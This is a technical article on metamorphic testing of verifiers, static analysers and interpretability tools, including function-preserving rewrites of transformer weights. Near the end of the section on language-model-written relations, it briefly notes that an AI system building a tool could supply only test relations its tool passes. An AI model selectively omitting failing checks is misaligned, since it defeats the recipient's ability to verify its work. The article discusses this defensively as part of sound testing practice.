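A static analyser's warnings should not depend on details that don't affect what the program does. Suppose the analyser warns that the Java call name.length() may fail because name may be null. If the program instead copies name into another variable t and calls t.length(), the call can fail for the same reason, so the warning should remain.

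Zhang, Pei and colleagues built on this in *Statfier* (2023). They took sample programs from analysers' own test suites and documentation, rewrote them without changing their meaning, and looked for warnings that appeared or disappeared. They found 79 bugs in five analysers, and developers had confirmed 46 of them.

In *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, Chen and Furia (2018) did something similar for Boogie, a language and verifier that many other verification tools build on. They started from programs that Boogie could verify and made random sequences of small edits, such as swapping two declarations, merging two preconditions into one, or negating the condition of an "if" and swapping its branches. Under Boogie's language definition, none of these edits changes what a program means. Chen and Furia also tried removing the hints that guide the solver's use of "for all" statements,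 but they ran that edit separately because it can affect what the solver proves.

One of Chen and Furia's examples has five declarations: a function, a rule about the function, an array, a rule that the array is sorted, and a short procedure that uses both. The declarations can be ordered in 120 ways without changing the program's meaning. Boogie verifies exactly half of these versions, and Chen and Furia could find no simple pattern in which ones. They translated all 120 for another verifier, Why3, which verified every one using the same underlying solver. This suggests that the problem comes from how Boogie presents the program to the solver.

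The full experiment ran Boogie on more than 87,000 variants of 135 programs. For 16 of the programs, Boogie failed to verify at least one variant.

### False acceptance or mere instability

None of the 16 failures reveals a soundness bug, which would mean that Boogie accepts false claims. When Boogie fails to verify a program, the program may be wrong, or Boogie may need more information to find the proof. Rejecting a rewritten version of a correct program can therefore leave a user hunting for an error that isn't there.

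To catch false acceptance, the source test has to be a program known to be faulty. The tester can apply the same rewriting edits, and the relation is that the verifier must not accept any version of the program.

| Source test | Answer that breaks the relation | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A correct program that the verifier accepts | "Cannot verify" for a rewritten version | Instability |
| A faulty program | "Verified" for a rewritten version | False acceptance |
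| Two satisfiable formulas | "Unsatisfiable" for the joined formula | A wrong answer that can make a verifier accept faulty code |
| Two unsatisfiable formulas | "Satisfiable" for the joined formula | A wrong answer that can cause a false alarm |
| A program that the verifier accepts but may be faulty | "Cannot verify" for a rewritten version | Either instability or false acceptance of the original |

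Chen and Furia also tried programs that Boogie rejects, but concentrated on verified ones because random edits are unlikely to turn a rejected program into an accepted one. A faulty program is therefore a better starting point if it fails only on a rare input or only after many steps, because the verifier can more easily miss the fault.

A tester can easily find a false assertion about a program by running it. The ten-line program above prints 6 on input 4, so the assertion "s is not 6" at the end fails for that input. This run proves that an analyser is wrong if it calls the assertion safe for every input. The tester can then rewrite the program in many ways and put the same false assertion in each version.

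*Interrogation Testing of Program Analyzers for Soundness and Precision Issues* (Kaindlstorfer, Isychev and colleagues, 2024) records an analyser's answers to past queries and checks new answers against them. For example, if an analyser reports that x is always below 10 at some point in a program and later reports that x can reach 25 there, it has contradicted itself. One of the two answers is wrong, but the contradiction alone doesn't show whether the error is a false acceptance or a false alarm. An answer of "unknown" would not contradict the earlier one.

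### Why the two methods find different faults

In *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube, which each check Java programs against hundreds of rules. They first examined 350 faults that the analysers' developers had confirmed and fixed. In 80 cases the analyser missed a real flaw, and in 270 it raised a false alarm. Language features or libraries that the analyser didn't handle, such as Java's compact notation for functions, accounted for 101 of the 350.

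This analysis guided the design of a metamorphic test, which found 14 new faults. Twelve were missed warnings and two were false alarms. Developers confirmed 11 and fixed nine.

Differential testing can miss faults like these because it needs two analysers that are supposed to give the same warning. PMD has 325 rules for Java, SpotBugs 468 and SonarQube 618, and the rules differ between tools. For instance, PMD has a rule against abstract classes that contain no abstract methods. If SpotBugs has no such rule, the tester can't use the absence of a SpotBugs warning to judge PMD. Metamorphic testing can instead compare PMD's warnings on the original class and a rewritten version. It can also reveal that every analyser misses a flaw in the rewritten version, as long as one of them reports it in the original.

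Differential testing can catch faults that metamorphic testing misses because they affect both versions of a program equally. A PMD rule meant to warn about direct use of threads in certain Java applications also warned about Runnable, a standard Java type that the rule's designers had misunderstood. Rewriting the rest of the program leaves Runnable in place, so PMD gives the same false alarm twice and passes the metamorphic test. A second analyser with a correct version of the rule would not raise the alarm, and the difference would reveal the fault. Cui and colleagues traced 21 of the 350 old faults to flawed rules like this one.

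Metamorphic testing is better suited to finding faults in how a tool handles a language feature, which are usually implementation mistakes, than faults in the rule itself, which are mistakes about what the tool should do. For a tool from an untrusted builder, a tester should therefore also compare some results with an independent statement of the tool's purpose.

### Hiding a known error in a neural network

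A neural-network verifier tries to prove a property of a network for every input in some region. A common property is that small changes to an input never change its classification. The tester picks an input, allows each of its numbers to move up or down by at most ε, and asks the verifier to prove that the network gives the right class throughout the resulting box. Any misclassified point in the box is a counterexample.

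Verifiers usually begin with a quick search for counterexamples, known as an adversarial attack, which repeatedly nudges the input towards a wrong classification. If the attack finds nothing, the verifier attempts a proof. On the hardest problems, one verifier may report a proof while the others find neither a proof nor a counterexample, so there is nothing to compare the claim with. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a benchmark of vision transformers, but those results later turned out to be unsound.

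In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by training the network to misclassify a random point near a corner of the box, so they knew in advance that a counterexample existed. A box with 25 inputs has more than 33 million corners, so an attack is unlikely to find the right one. They also trained the network to classify correctly every other point that attacks could find.

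These two goals conflict. If the network misclassifies the chosen point by a wide margin, an attack can find the error more easily, so training stops increasing the wrong class's lead once it reaches 0.01. Correcting the network on the latest attack points can also undo earlier corrections, so Zhou and colleagues kept training on attack points from the last 300 rounds. In a separate comparison on four network configurations, no counterexample stayed hidden when training used only the latest round's points.

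They planted ten counterexamples in each of 26 small networks, then ran much stronger attacks and discarded every case in which an attack succeeded, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. They also included 260 ordinary problems without planted counterexamples, so a developer couldn't assume that every property was false. Anyone can check a planted counterexample by running the network on it once, without trusting the verifier or the people who trained the network.

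Three well-established verifiers reported proofs of false properties:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT accepted false properties of networks with average-pooling layers. These layers slide a small window over an image and average the values inside it. Both verifiers used a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moves by exactly its own width. It silently gave wrong results when that wasn't so. Its developers have fixed the bug.
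- The 2023 version of Marabou accepted 19 of 20 false properties of vision transformers and all ten for one other network. Its developers suspect the way it works with an outside optimisation program, but the cause is unknown.

On one of the average-pooling networks, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both accepted all nine false properties when they used the same proof strategy, so a tester who compared only these two verifiers would have seen no disagreement.

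A verifier can also pass SoundnessBench by proving very little, because running out of time on a false property doesn't count as accepting it. Zhou and colleagues broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a fault had to be before the benchmark detected it. One fault shrank the ranges of values that the verifier considered, which leaves out possible counterexamples. On the four networks they tried, the ranges had to shrink by 26% to 50% before the verifier accepted even one false property. Smaller faults went undetected, presumably because the verifier still couldn't complete a proof.

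#### What the 2025 competition did with the benchmark

The α,β-CROWN team entered a version of SoundnessBench with 50 false properties in the 2025 competition. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT found counterexamples to 30 but reported another 12 as proved, and the verifier CORA reported 18 as proved.

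A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, but the official ranking counted all 30 false proofs as correct. The competition's rules were based on the assumption that the right answer was generally unknown. A counterexample counted against another verifier's proof only if it still broke the property when the organisers ran the network on it. The organisers found that, because of rounding, the same counterexample could break a property on one machine and narrowly fail to break it on another, so they published a second ranking with a tolerance of one millionth.

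| Verifier | Counterexamples found | False proofs | Points in the official ranking | Points with the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 50 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| NeuralSAT | 30 | 12 | 420 | −1,500 |
| CORA | 0 | 18 | 180 | −2,700 |

The official scores also gave α,β-CROWN credit for all 50 counterexamples, so on at least 18 problems two verifiers got credit for opposite answers. The benchmark's designers knew the right answer each time, but the scoring didn't use it. Kaulen and colleagues write that future competitions will explore using known answers as the ground truth.

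This version of the benchmark also lacked the ordinary problems that Zhou and colleagues had mixed in. A developer who knows that every property is false can set a verifier to search for counterexamples and never attempt a proof, and so avoid running the code the benchmark is supposed to test.

SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the same competition, doesn't have this weakness. It consists of 100 small networks, each encoding a logical formula generated with a known answer. Half the formulas are satisfiable and half are not, so a verifier has to find 50 counterexamples and 50 proofs. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA got all 100 right. PyRAT made no errors and found all 50 counterexamples, but it found only nine proofs. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers, which is less surprising because it samples points from the region instead of attempting a real proof.

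The competition also included a metamorphic benchmark. Relusplitter changes a network into an equivalent one on which the same property is harder to verify. Five verifiers took part, and none received a penalty for a wrong answer.

### Who writes the relations

Language models are an obvious candidate for coming up with these relations. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this for fuzzing, which runs software on enormous numbers of generated inputs, in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*. A small program called a driver passes each input to the library under test. The group inspected 1,068 drivers from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. Nearly two thirds could detect a bug only if the library crashed, and just 18.9% checked whether the library's results were right.

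Qian and colleagues asked three language models to write metamorphic relations for ten libraries, including some for reading XML files and some for compressing data. The models produced 3,475 relations. The team removed 157 duplicates, then two members checked the rest by hand and kept a relation only if both agreed that it applied. They rejected 633, or about one in five. The share of usable relations ranged from 71.1% for GLM-4-Plus to 82.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of the three models, so more recent models may do better.

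Turning relations into working tests was harder. The models wrote 12,351 new drivers from the approved relations, and 10,607 of them compiled. Qian and colleagues fuzzed each of these for five minutes and discarded any that crashed in more than 0.01% of runs or reached too little of the library's code. This left 6,228 drivers, about half of those written. Of the discarded drivers, 98.7% crashed too often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models tend to write checks that raise false alarms, even when the relation is sound.

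The surviving drivers produced 1,528 distinct crashes in three-hour runs, compared with two for the original drivers. This is not a count of bugs. Failed checks in the drivers caused 1,466 of the crashes, and the researchers warn that false alarms may remain among these. The other 62 were memory errors, which don't depend on whether a relation is true, although a badly written driver can cause them too.

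Discarding drivers that frequently fail makes sense for mature libraries, which should satisfy a true relation nearly all the time, but it's risky for a new tool. If the tool gives wrong answers on one input in 1,000, a correct relation could fail ten times as often as the filter allows, and the tester would discard the test that had found the fault. For a tool that an AI system has just written, someone should look at the relations that fail most often before discarding them.

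### Checking a relation before blaming the tool

When a relation fails, the tester should first try to prove it again from the definition of what the tool does, writing out every condition. In semantic fusion, z = x + y works because the tester can always recover x as z − y. With z = x × y, recovering x means dividing by y, which fails when y is 0. Such a condition is easy to miss when the relation is stated in ordinary language. Qian and colleagues give their models an example in which adding an attribute to an XML element should increase its number of attributes by one. That's true only if the element doesn't already have an attribute with that name, because XML doesn't allow duplicates.

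It also helps to try the relation on cases small enough to solve completely. For a joined formula, a short program can try all values of x, y and z between −20 and 20. If it finds a solution to a formula that should be unsatisfiable, the relation or the code that built the formula is wrong. Finding no solution is weaker evidence, since one may lie outside that range.

The code that makes the follow-up test can have bugs too. Suppose the ten-line C program had no braces on its sixth line, and the tester deleted "s = s - 2 * i;" as text. The "if" would then apply to the next statement, "s = s + i;". On input 4 the program would print 0 instead of 6, so a correct compiler would appear to have a bug. One precaution is to run the code that makes the variants without having it change anything. Chen and Furia did this with the part of their tool that writes programs back out as text, and confirmed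 that it didn't affect whether Boogie verified them.

Comparing outputs too strictly can also cause false alarms. Reordering the attributes of an XML element doesn't change its meaning, but a library may write them out in the new order. A test that compares the outputs character by character will then fail, even though they mean the same thing. Comparing the attributes as an unordered set avoids this.

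If another tool of the same kind is available, the tester can run it on the same pair of inputs. If every tool violates the relation, the relation itself is more likely to be wrong, though the tools may share a bug. If only one does, as with Boogie and Why3, the tester has more reason to investigate that tool.

These checks don't depend on who wrote the relation, so a recipient can use relations from the AI system that built the tool. The recipient still needs some relations from other sources, because a builder can supply relations that are all true but leave out every one that its tool would fail.

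## Rewriting a network without changing what it computes

Compiler testers can delete code that never runs from a program and check that the output stays the same. The neural network equivalent is a *function-preserving rewrite*, also called a reparameterization, which changes the weights but keeps the output the same for every input. The original network is the source test and the rewritten network is the follow-up test.

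The correct result from an interpretability tool after a rewrite depends on what the tool reports. A report is *invariant* if the rewrite leaves it unchanged, and *equivariant* if it changes exactly as the rewrite implies. Suppose a rewrite swaps units 3 and 8 in a layer. The statement "four units in this layer matter" should be invariant, while a list of those four units should be equivariant, so if unit 3 was on the list before, unit 8 should be on it afterwards.

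### Five rewrites

In the proofs, vectors are rows, so xW is the vector x multiplied by the weight matrix W. The transformer block that processes each position separately computes h = φ(xW + b), then adds hV to the residual stream. Here x is what the block reads from the stream, b is a list of constants called biases, V holds the outgoing weights, and φ acts on each number separately. Each number in h is the activation of one *hidden unit*. In a ReLU unit, φ replaces negative numbers with 0 and keeps the rest.

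An attention head computes a query q, a key k and a value v at each position. The dot product q · k of one position's query and another's key determines the attention score between them. The head mixes the values using these scores, then multiplies the mixture by its output weights O.

| Rewrite | Change to the weights | Why the output stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permute the hidden units | Reorder the columns of W, the entries of b and the rows of V in the same way | hV is a sum over units, and the order of a sum doesn't matter |
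| Scale a ReLU unit by α > 0 | Multiply its incoming weights and bias by α and its outgoing weights by 1/α | ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), and α × 1/α = 1 |
| Scale a head's queries and keys | Multiply the query weights and biases by c and the key weights and biases by 1/c | (cq) · (k/c) = q · k |
| Scale a head's values and output | Multiply the value weights and biases by c and the output weights by 1/c | (cv)(O/c) = vO |
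| Rotate the residual stream by R | Replace each matrix W that reads from the stream by RᵀW, and each matrix W and bias b that write to it by WR and bR | (xR)(RᵀW) = xW, and xR + yR = (x + y)R |

In the last row, R is an *orthogonal* matrix, meaning that RRᵀ is the identity. Multiplying by R preserves lengths and angles. "Rotation" here includes mirror images.

The scaling rewrites don't work for networks that use GELU, a smooth function, instead of ReLU. GELU turns 1 into 0.841 and 2 into 1.954, which is more than twice 0.841, so scaling such a unit changes the network's output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives an alternative rewrite for SwiGLU units, which are common in recent language models. A SwiGLU unit multiplies two numbers, a gate and a second number u. The tester can scale u by c and the outgoing weights by 1/c, leaving the gate unchanged.

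Kim adds two conditions for attention. In some models, several query heads share one key and one value, so all the heads in the group need the same c. Many models also use RoPE, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position in the text. Scaling still works with RoPE because scaling a vector before or after rotating it gives the same result. But RoPE generally rules out a broader rewrite that mixes the numbers within a query and undoes the mixing in the key. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, could include rotations inside each head, along with renumbering the heads, because the study's small transformer handled positions differently.

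### Which rotations preserve the output

The proof for rotations left out normalisation, which the network applies to the residual stream before a layer uses it, usually with RMSNorm or LayerNorm. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, a measure of its size, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a *gain*. LayerNorm does the same but first subtracts the average of the coordinates.

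A rotation preserves a vector's size, so it doesn't affect the division in RMSNorm, but it does interfere with the gains. If one coordinate has a gain of 2 and another a gain of 1, a rotation that blends them produces new coordinates for which no pair of gains gives the right result. We can *fold* the gains into the next weight matrix by multiplying each row of that matrix by the corresponding gain and then setting the gain to 1, after which any orthogonal matrix works.

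LayerNorm subtracts the average of the stream's coordinates, so a rewrite must also preserve that average. For example, the stream (3, 1) has average 2, and subtracting it gives (1, −1). If a rewrite flips the sign of the second coordinate, the stream becomes (3, −1), and subtracting its average, 1, gives (2, −2). To preserve the computation, the result would have to be (1, 1), which is (1, −1) with the same flip applied. The average is proportional to the dot product of the stream with the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1), so a rotation that leaves this vector in place leaves every average unchanged.

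| Normalisation | Gains folded into the next weights | Gains left in place |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Any orthogonal matrix | Signed permutations: reorder the coordinates and flip any of their signs |
| LayerNorm | Orthogonal matrices that fix the all-ones vector | Permutations, with the option of flipping every sign at once |

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) states the conditions for folded gains, and *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves the conditions for gains left in place. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have equal gains at every normalisation step, because a rewrite could mix such a pair freely. Sweeney looked for these pairs in five public models and found none.

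A tester can produce a random rotation for RMSNorm by filling a square matrix with random numbers and applying QR factorisation, which extracts an orthogonal matrix. For LayerNorm, Karasan chose coordinates in which the all-ones direction was the first axis, rotated the remaining axes at random and changed back to the original coordinates.

### Two units, worked by hand

Suppose a network's output is 3h₁ + 2h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of its two hidden units. On an input where both activations are 1, the output is 5. If we multiply the second unit's activation by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the output is 3 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, which is still 5.

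| Measure of importance | Unit 1, before and after | Unit 2, before | Unit 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Outgoing weight | 3 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Activation × outgoing weight | 3 | 2 | 2 |

A tool that ranks units by activation ties units 1 and 2 before the rewrite and puts unit 2 first afterwards. Scaling unit 1 by 10 instead would have put unit 1 first. Ranking by outgoing weight gives the same order before and after this rewrite, but the order changes if the tester scales unit 2 by 0.1, which raises its outgoing weight to 20. The product of a unit's activation and its outgoing weight never changes, because the scaling factors cancel.

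Passing this test doesn't make the product a good measure of importance. If unit 1 has an activation of 1 on every input, it adds 3 to every output, so it can't account for a difference between two outputs. Kim makes the general point that invariance removes an ambiguity but doesn't guarantee a useful selection of components.

Some compression software rescales or rotates networks in these ways before shrinking them, so an analysis tool may well receive a network that someone has already rewritten. Training doesn't equalize scales either. Kim found that paired attention matrices in eight public models differed in scale, and balancing them required factors between 0.837 and 1.077.

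### Running the test

The procedure is the same for every rewrite:

1. Write down the rewrite and how it should change the tool's report.
2. Apply the rewrite to a copy of the network.
3. Run both networks on the same inputs and confirm that their outputs match.
4. Run the tool on both, with the same inputs, settings and random seed.
5. Map the second report back, by undoing any renumbering or rotation.
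6. Compare the two reports.

If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the test is invalid, because the tool may be correctly reporting a real difference between the networks. The proof covers every input, so the output check is for catching mistakes in the code that applies the rewrite. A common mistake would be rotating a weight matrix but not its bias.

How well this check works depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Computers often run language models in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits, while the 32-bit format float32 has about seven. At low precision, sums that are mathematically equal can produce different results. Chang and Chang (2025), in *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers*, give the example of an attention score. A program can add the products of query and key and divide the total by a constant, or divide each product before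 adding. Rounding can make the two results differ enough to change the predicted word when the top two words are nearly tied.

*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) measured such effects on the *logits*, the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities, in a model with about 7 billion weights. Converting the model from float32 to bf16 changed the most affected logit by 0.26 on average. Switching between two mathematically equivalent ways of computing attention changed it by about 0.00006 in float32 but by 2.08 in bf16.

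Sweeney applied valid rewrites to seven models in float32, and no logit changed by more than 0.00013. Two deliberately invalid rewrites caused much larger changes. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed logits by as much as 105.8, and leaving some biases unrotated in another model changed them by 10.1. A smaller mistake might change the logits by 0.05, which would be detectable in float32 but indistinguishable from rounding error in bf16, so the tester should run the check in float32 or better. Kim also switches off TF32, a setting on some graphics processors that speeds up float32 multiplication by rounding the numbers first.

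Even in float32, rounding occasionally changes a prediction. In one of Kim's checks on a version of GPT-2, the most likely next word changed at 0.05% of positions. The scaling rewrites can avoid nearly all of this rounding error by scaling by a power of two. Computers store these numbers in base 2, so multiplying by 4, for example, changes only the exponent, and the outputs should match exactly unless a number becomes too large or too small to store.

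Matching outputs don't prove that the rewrite took place. If the script saves the original network twice by mistake, the outputs match and every tool passes. The tester should confirm that the weights have changed, and should try an invalid rewrite, as Sweeney did, to make sure the output check rejects it.

### What to demand of each kind of tool

| What the tool reports | What should happen after a rewrite |
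|---|---|
| Scores for parts of the input | The scores stay the same |
| A ranking of heads or hidden units | The ranking stays the same once the tester undoes any renumbering |
| A circuit | The same heads, units and connections remain, again after renumbering |
| The directions of a sparse autoencoder | The directions rotate with the activations, and their strengths stay the same |
| Individual coordinates of the residual stream | They follow a signed permutation, but have no counterparts after a general rotation |

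**Input attribution.** Many attribution methods use the *gradient*, the list of rates at which the output changes with each input number. If two networks have the same output for every input, they also have the same gradient at every input, and therefore the same integrated gradients, which average these rates along a line. A correct implementation of these methods must pass the test, so a failure reveals a coding error, but a pass isn't evidence that the method is good. The test is more informative for methods that send scores backwards through the layers using their own rules, because the proof doesn't cover them.

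A language model's input is text, so tools usually compute the gradient with respect to the vector that represents each token. This vector is the start of the residual stream, so rotating the stream rotates both the vector and its gradient. The score for a single coordinate can then change, but the dot product of the vector and its gradient, which many tools report as the token's score, stays the same because rotations preserve dot products.

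**Heads and hidden units.** Pruning software sometimes ranks heads by the size of the gradient with respect to their weights. Multiplying a head's query weights by c divides their gradient by c, because each unit of change in the larger weights now makes less difference. The gradient of the key weights grows by the same factor. If a and b are the squared sizes of the two gradients, the head's squared score becomes

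a/c² + bc².

Suppose head A has a = b = 1 and head B has a = b = 4. Their squared scores are 2 and 8, so head B ranks higher. If the tester rewrites head A with c = 3, its squared score becomes 1/9 + 9, or about 9.1, and it ranks above head B although no output has changed. Kim proves that a tester can produce any ranking of the heads this way, unless some of these gradients are zero. The ranking therefore cannot be evidence about the function the network computes. How far such rankings move in real models has to be measured in the audits.

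Multiplying the size of each weight matrix by the size of its gradient gives a score that passes the test, because c cancels. Removing a head and measuring the change in the output also passes, because the head adds the same vector to the residual stream before and after the rewrite.

**Circuits.** Replacing a head's output with its output on another sentence should also pass, because the rewrite changes both outputs in the same way. A tool that instead adds random noise of a fixed size to the head's values would fail. If the rewrite multiplies the values by 10, the same noise has a tenth of the effect, so a head that seemed sensitive before the rewrite may no longer seem so.

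**Sparse autoencoders.** If a rewrite rotates each activation vector x into xR, the tester must also rotate the sparse autoencoder (SAE). The encoder matrix W becomes RᵀW, each decoder direction d becomes dR, and the decoder bias b becomes bR. The SAE then computes the same feature activations as before, and its reconstruction is rotated by R, so the reconstruction error has the same size. Sweeney proves this for signed permutations, and the same algebra works for any rotation.

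This test can catch a tool that feeds the SAE the wrong activations or leaves out a constant. It can also catch a tool that describes each direction by its largest coordinates, since a general rotation changes which coordinates are largest. It cannot show that the directions represent anything real, because a dictionary of random directions would also pass.

Retraining an SAE on the rotated activations is a weaker test. Dictionaries vary between training runs anyway, so a different dictionary doesn't show that the rotation caused the change. A tester can make the comparison fairer by using the same data in the same order and rotating the SAE's starting weights. With plain gradient descent, the two runs should then match apart from rounding. With Adam, the usual training algorithm, they generally won't, because Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

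It isn't clear whether anyone has published a test of SAEs under an exact general rotation. McCann ran a related test on separately trained networks. An SAE trained on one network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant would have, but it worked nearly as well as on its own network after McCann fitted a rotation between the two sets of activations. The networks were not exact rewrites of each other and the rotation was only a best fit, so the remaining difference could have come from the networks rather than the SAE.

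Rewriting a network without changing what it computes can rule out a measurement before anyone uses it. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, worked with the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates the residual stream at an intermediate layer into word probabilities. For each layer, the lens uses a matrix J of average rates at which the final stream changes with that layer's stream. An equivalent network could have a stream twice as large at one layer, though an ordinary transformer would need an extra multiplier between layers to do this. Each entry of J for that layer would then be half as large, so the size of J depends on the scale of the stream as well as the function the network computes. Mazaheri therefore based no claims on the size of J. The word probabilities would not change, because the halved matrix multiplies a doubled stream.

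### Same function, different mechanism

In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed *implementation invariance* as one of the axioms behind integrated gradients. It requires an attribution method to give the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. This requirement is too strong for a tool that reports mechanism, because two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

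Consider two small networks that both output the largest of three numbers a, b and c.

- Network A computes m = a + ReLU(b − a), which is the larger of a and b. It then outputs m + ReLU(c − m).
- Network B computes n = b + ReLU(c − b), which is the larger of b and c. It then outputs n + ReLU(a − n).

For a = 2, b = 5 and c = 9, both networks output 9. A small increase in c raises both outputs by that amount, and small changes to a or b don't change either output, so both gradients are (0, 0, 1). An input attribution method should give the two networks the same scores.

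However, the networks make different comparisons. If the tester sets the first ReLU unit to 0, network A still outputs 9, because m falls from 5 to 2 and the second unit makes up the difference. In network B, n falls from 9 to 5 and so does the output. A circuit-discovery tool that gave the same report for both networks would be wrong about at least one of them. So McCann requires an explanation to predict both a network's output and the effects of changing its parts.

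Implementation invariance also requires the two functions to agree on every possible input vector, including those between the inputs that people use. For example, x and x² agree at 0 and 1, but their gradients at 1 are 1 and 2. Two language models could therefore give the same output for every text and still have different gradients, because most vectors don't represent any token. The rewrites in the catalogue avoid this problem because their proofs hold for all vectors.

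A natural reply is to weaken the axiom so that a mechanism tool would have to treat two networks alike only if one or more of the listed rewrites turn one into the other. The tool could then treat the two networks above differently. Renumbering and positive scaling cannot change which inputs activate a ReLU unit, and rotating the stream doesn't affect hidden units at all. The first unit of network A is active when b is greater than a, and no unit in network B is active on exactly those inputs, so these rewrites cannot turn A into B.

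It is reasonable to treat the listed rewrites as preserving the mechanism, because each one pairs every head and hidden unit in the original network with exactly one in the rewritten network, and removing either member of a pair has the same effect on the output. McCann goes further and calls two networks related in this way "literally the same model in every observable sense". That is true of their outputs and of the effect of removing a part, but not of the raw numbers inside them.

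But the list leaves out some changes that also seem harmless. In the earlier example, where the output is 3h₁ + 2h₂ and both activations are 1, we can replace unit 1 with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1.5. The output stays the same for every input, and the network still works in much the same way. Yet activation times outgoing weight, which passed under every scaling, fails here. It ranked unit 1 first before the change, but now ranks unit 2 first, with a score of 2 against 1.5 for each copy.

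Whether this is a fault depends on the tool's claim. If the tool claims to find the single unit whose removal matters most, the new ranking is correct, because removing one copy now lowers the output by only 1.5. If it claims to find the most important signal, it should have treated the two copies as one signal. The listed rewrites are therefore the minimum that a tool that reports mechanism should pass. For other equivalent networks, the tester must first work out what the tool's claim implies.

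### When a coordinate means something

The weaker axiom may still be too strict. Some coordinates of a network may be special, and a tool that detects them would then be right to change its report when a rewrite mixes them together.

Rotating the hidden units of a ReLU network can change what it computes, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two units receive 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If a rewrite first rotates the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. The catalogue therefore includes renumbering and scaling hidden units, but not rotating them.

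The residual stream is a less clear case, because training might favour some of its coordinates. Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) point out in *ARO* that a network's loss has rotational symmetries but update rules such as Adam's do not. On its first step, Adam changes every weight by about the same amount, regardless of its gradient's size. If two weights have gradients of 3 and 1, Adam moves along the direction (1, 1). In rotated coordinates where the gradient lies along one axis, Adam moves along that axis, which is the direction (3, 1) in the original coordinates. So a network that is rotated and then trained further with Adam will generally end up different from the unrotated network.

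Sweeney gives some evidence that coordinates keep their identity within a family of models. Between a 1.5-billion-weight base model and a version trained further on mathematics, 96.2% of the residual coordinates still matched their old positions. The matches mostly disappeared between separately trained models. For two 0.5-billion-weight models from different generations, only 28 of 896 coordinates had a partner that stayed the same across different kinds of text. A coordinate can therefore be a useful label within one family.

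McCann argues that separately trained networks differ by an essentially random rotation, which would suggest that training doesn't favor particular axes. Two of the checks behind this claim measure the fitted rotation's distance from the identity and the spread of its eigenvalues. Both would give nearly the same result for a random signed permutation, which maps each axis exactly onto another, so they can't rule out that each network has special axes in a different order. The networks were also small, with at most about 70 million weights.

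Quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer digits to save memory and time, gives the clearest evidence that coordinates are meaningful. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a translation chip that works with 8-bit integers. A few coordinates of the residual stream were so large that the rounding steps had to be coarse, which wiped out much of the detail in the others. Rotating the stream spread the large values over all the coordinates. The rotation did not change what the network computed in ordinary arithmetic, but with 8-bit rounding it raised the signal-to-noise ratio from about 24 to 36 decibels. The chip had been producing garbage, and after the rotation it produced the exact reference translation.

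After quantization, the original and rotated networks no longer compute the same function, so they fail the output check and the tester cannot use them as a pair. The tester can instead rewrite the network before quantization and test the tool on the full-precision versions. If the tool has to work on the quantized network, permutations usually still preserve what the network computes, because numbers that share one rounding scale round the same way in any order.

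None of this justifies a claim about what a finished, full-precision network computes. Karasan requires that a statistic interpreted as a property of the model's function be the same for every way of writing that function. "Coordinate 17 is unusually large" can be true of one set of stored weights, and an engineer who wants to quantize them needs to know it. "Coordinate 17 detects safety tests", however, is a claim about how the network works, and it should have named a direction instead of a coordinate if a rotation spreads that signal over a thousand coordinates without changing the network's behaviour.

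A builder could exploit this distinction by waiting for a test to fail and then claiming that the coordinates were meaningful after all. The recipient should therefore ask, before running any tests, what the tool's report describes and which rewrites should leave the report unchanged.

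## What audits of interpretability tools under equivalent rewrites have found

Several kinds of report have failed tests like these on real networks. The earlier tests altered the input, but two audits in 2026 rewrote the weights and traced the effect on decisions such as which attention heads to delete.

### Shifting and reordering the input

A *saliency map* is an input attribution that scores every pixel of an image. In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (2017), Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues added a constant to every input and adjusted the network's first-layer biases to cancel it. The adjusted network gave the same output for a shifted image as the original network gave for the original image. As Kim recounts, some saliency methods still produced different maps.

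For example, a network that outputs 3x₁ + 2x₂ gives 5 for the input (1, 1). If we add 4 to the second number of every input and subtract 8 from the output to compensate, the input becomes (1, 5) and the output is still 5.

| Attribution method | Scores before the shift | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |
| Gradient × input | 3 and 2 | 3 and 10 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) both times | 3 and 2 | 3 and 10 |
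| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the input | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 |

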